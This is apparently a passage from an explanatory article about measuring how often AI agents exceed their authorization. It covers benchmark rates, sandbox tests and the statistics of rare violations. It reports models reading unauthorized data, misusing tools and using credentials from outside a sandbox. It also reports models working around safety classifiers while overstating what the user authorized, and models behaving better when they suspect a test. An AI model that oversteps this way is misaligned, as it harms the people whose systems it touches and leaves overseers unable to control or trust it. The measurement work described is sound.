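Most of the violations in this benchmark would not count under Kanchi's definition, because they consist of looking at data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 collected data it was not authorized to see in 45% of its runs. It used a tool outside its limits in 14%, went beyond the requested objective in 13%, and continued past the end of its task in 15%. For a company worried about deleted databases, the last three figures matter more than the overall rate of 57%.

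The 13 models, taken together, exceeded their authorization in 34.1% of runs on tasks in IT and cloud computing, the field closest to system administration. The rate for office productivity tasks was 49.5%.

These rates are high partly by design. Cao and colleagues ran two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Llama-3.3-70B, four times each on every draft task, and normally kept a task only if at least two of the eight runs included a violation. Those two models later had the highest rates in their respective families, perhaps because the screening favored tasks on which they overstepped. The researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test and say that it doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

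Some tasks may also lack a usable legitimate route. A person who checked 20 of the tasks found a feasible route in 70% of them. But at least one model completed 86% of the analysed tasks without a violation. Even if all of the remaining 14% forced agents to overstep, that would account for at most about 14 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 57 percentage points.

### Credentials and files from outside a sandbox

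Anthropic tests its models for behavior similar to that of the PocketOS agent, which used a token from an unrelated file. The test places a model in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs, that Anthropic has deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

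The drop from 39% to about 3% is large enough to matter, and it is consistent with the difference between older and newer Claude models in Kanchi's experiments. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to matter, since it would be only two runs in 1,000 scenarios.

In another test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), with effects on real people and organizations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The two tests produced different rates without contradicting each other, because they gave the model different tasks and counted different actions.

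A third figure from the same company is thousands of times smaller. Anthropic's internal monitoring found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorized. A completion is one model response, and an agent may produce hundreds during a task. If each had an independent 0.01% chance of including such an action, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of including at least one. The monitored work was also mostly ordinary, whereas every sandbox scenario tempts the model.

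### What a count of zero allows

When a model commits no violations in a test, its true rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large $n$ this is close to $3/n$.

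| Runs, all without a violation | Highest true rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 52 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Kanchi's 0 of 100 is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The limit is nearly 6% for each of the two models alone, which had 50 runs each. In the incident-queue condition, which produced the most violations in older models, each newer model had only 10 runs, so a rate of 26% is still plausible. The difference between the older and newer models is still real, because 26% is far below the 9 in 10 rate for Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5.

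Kanchi's 3% violation rate applies to situations designed to tempt the agent. At that rate, an agent that makes 2,000 changes a month would commit 60 violations a month if every change presented such a temptation, but only about one every seven weeks if one change in 100 did. No published measurement shows how often real administrative work tempts an agent in this way, and without that number nobody can convert a benchmark's rate into a forecast.

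Repeating the same task adds less information than the formula assumes. In the Authorization Drift Benchmark, the three models that overstepped most often did so in about 85% of their attempts at tasks where they overstepped at least once. If a researcher ran 10 tasks 10 times each and the repeats always gave the same result, the 100 runs would be only as informative as 10, and the limit would be 26% again. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need about 3,000 really different tasks.

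### Unclear assignments, suspicious models and fallible judges

Even a large sample gives a wrong rate of scope violations if people can't agree on what the assignment was. In one AuthorizationBench task, a user asked an agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent. The agent also sent the venues, cities, ticket tiers and a short memo. The human checker said it had exceeded the request, but the language model that judged the runs disagreed. Administrators' tickets are often vaguer than that request. When a ticket says something like "resolve an issue", reporting the unclear cases separately would be more honest than forcing each one into a yes or a no.

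A fixed list of forbidden actions avoids this argument but misses any violation that nobody foresaw. Both benchmarks use such a list, so they probably undercount violations. Kanchi's detector instead flags every change to a resource that belongs to someone else. This is more thorough, but it depends on ownership being clear, as it was by design in Kanchi's tests.

Using a language model as the judge introduces errors. The judge in AuthorizationBench agreed with a person on 97 of 100 runs. An error rate of 3% matters little when a fifth of runs include a violation, but when violations are rare, false flags can outnumber real ones. If 10 of 1,000 runs include a violation, and the judge finds all 10 but also wrongly flags 3% of the 990 clean runs, it will report about 40 violations, four times the true number. As models improve and violations become rarer, tests will need more accurate judges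 or a person to check every flagged run.

Models may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts in Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2 showed signs inside the model that this suspicion had shaped a real choice. The share for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Kanchi lists the same problem as a reason for caution about Opus 5.5's zeros.

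A model's suspicion that it is being tested could have a moderate or very large effect on how often it oversteps. Suppose a model oversteps in 3% of test runs, suspects a test in 43% of them, and never oversteps when it suspects one. It then oversteps in 5.3% of the remaining runs, which is the better forecast for live work. If the model suspects a test in nearly every run, though, too few other runs remain to estimate this rate. Researchers could give a model the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, or replay tickets from a real company's records.

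### Counting people's violations

None of these experiments gave the same tasks to people. Most employers might find it helpful if a human assistant sent a booking agent the venues along with the dates, so a rate of 19.2% may be less bad than it sounds. Without a human figure, the benchmarks can rank models but can't show whether agents overstep more than the people they replace.

Network engineers have some experience counting people's scope errors. *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (Sriram et al., 2016), a document from the IETF, which publishes internet standards, defines a route leak as the spread of routing announcements "beyond their intended scope". Sriram et al. write that leaks can be malicious but most often come from accidental misconfigurations. Because announcements pass from network to network, outsiders can see many of them without help from the company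 that made the mistake.

But outsiders can't see what the operator intended. In *Understanding BGP Misconfiguration* (2002), an early attempt to count routing mistakes, Mahajan, Wetherall and Anderson therefore looked for suspicious announcements in routing data and asked the operators involved what had happened. Their count covers more than route leaks, but it still doesn't give a rate per change, because routing data doesn't show how many times operators edited their routers.

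A route leak is usually a mistake about scope, but a scope violation can also be deliberate, as when an operator knowingly restarts another team's server. We therefore can't use counts of leaks to estimate how often people overstep deliberately, but the same method would work for that too.

Many companies already have most of the records they would need. Their ticket systems hold the assignments, their inventories list owners, and their audit logs record changes by both people and agents. A company could run a program like Kanchi's over last year's human changes and count those that touched something outside the ticket. It would then have to ask the owners of the affected systems whether they had agreed to the change, since engineers often get permission in conversations that no log records. The company could then calculate the rate of scope violations per human change and compare it with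 the rate for its agents on the same kinds of ticket.
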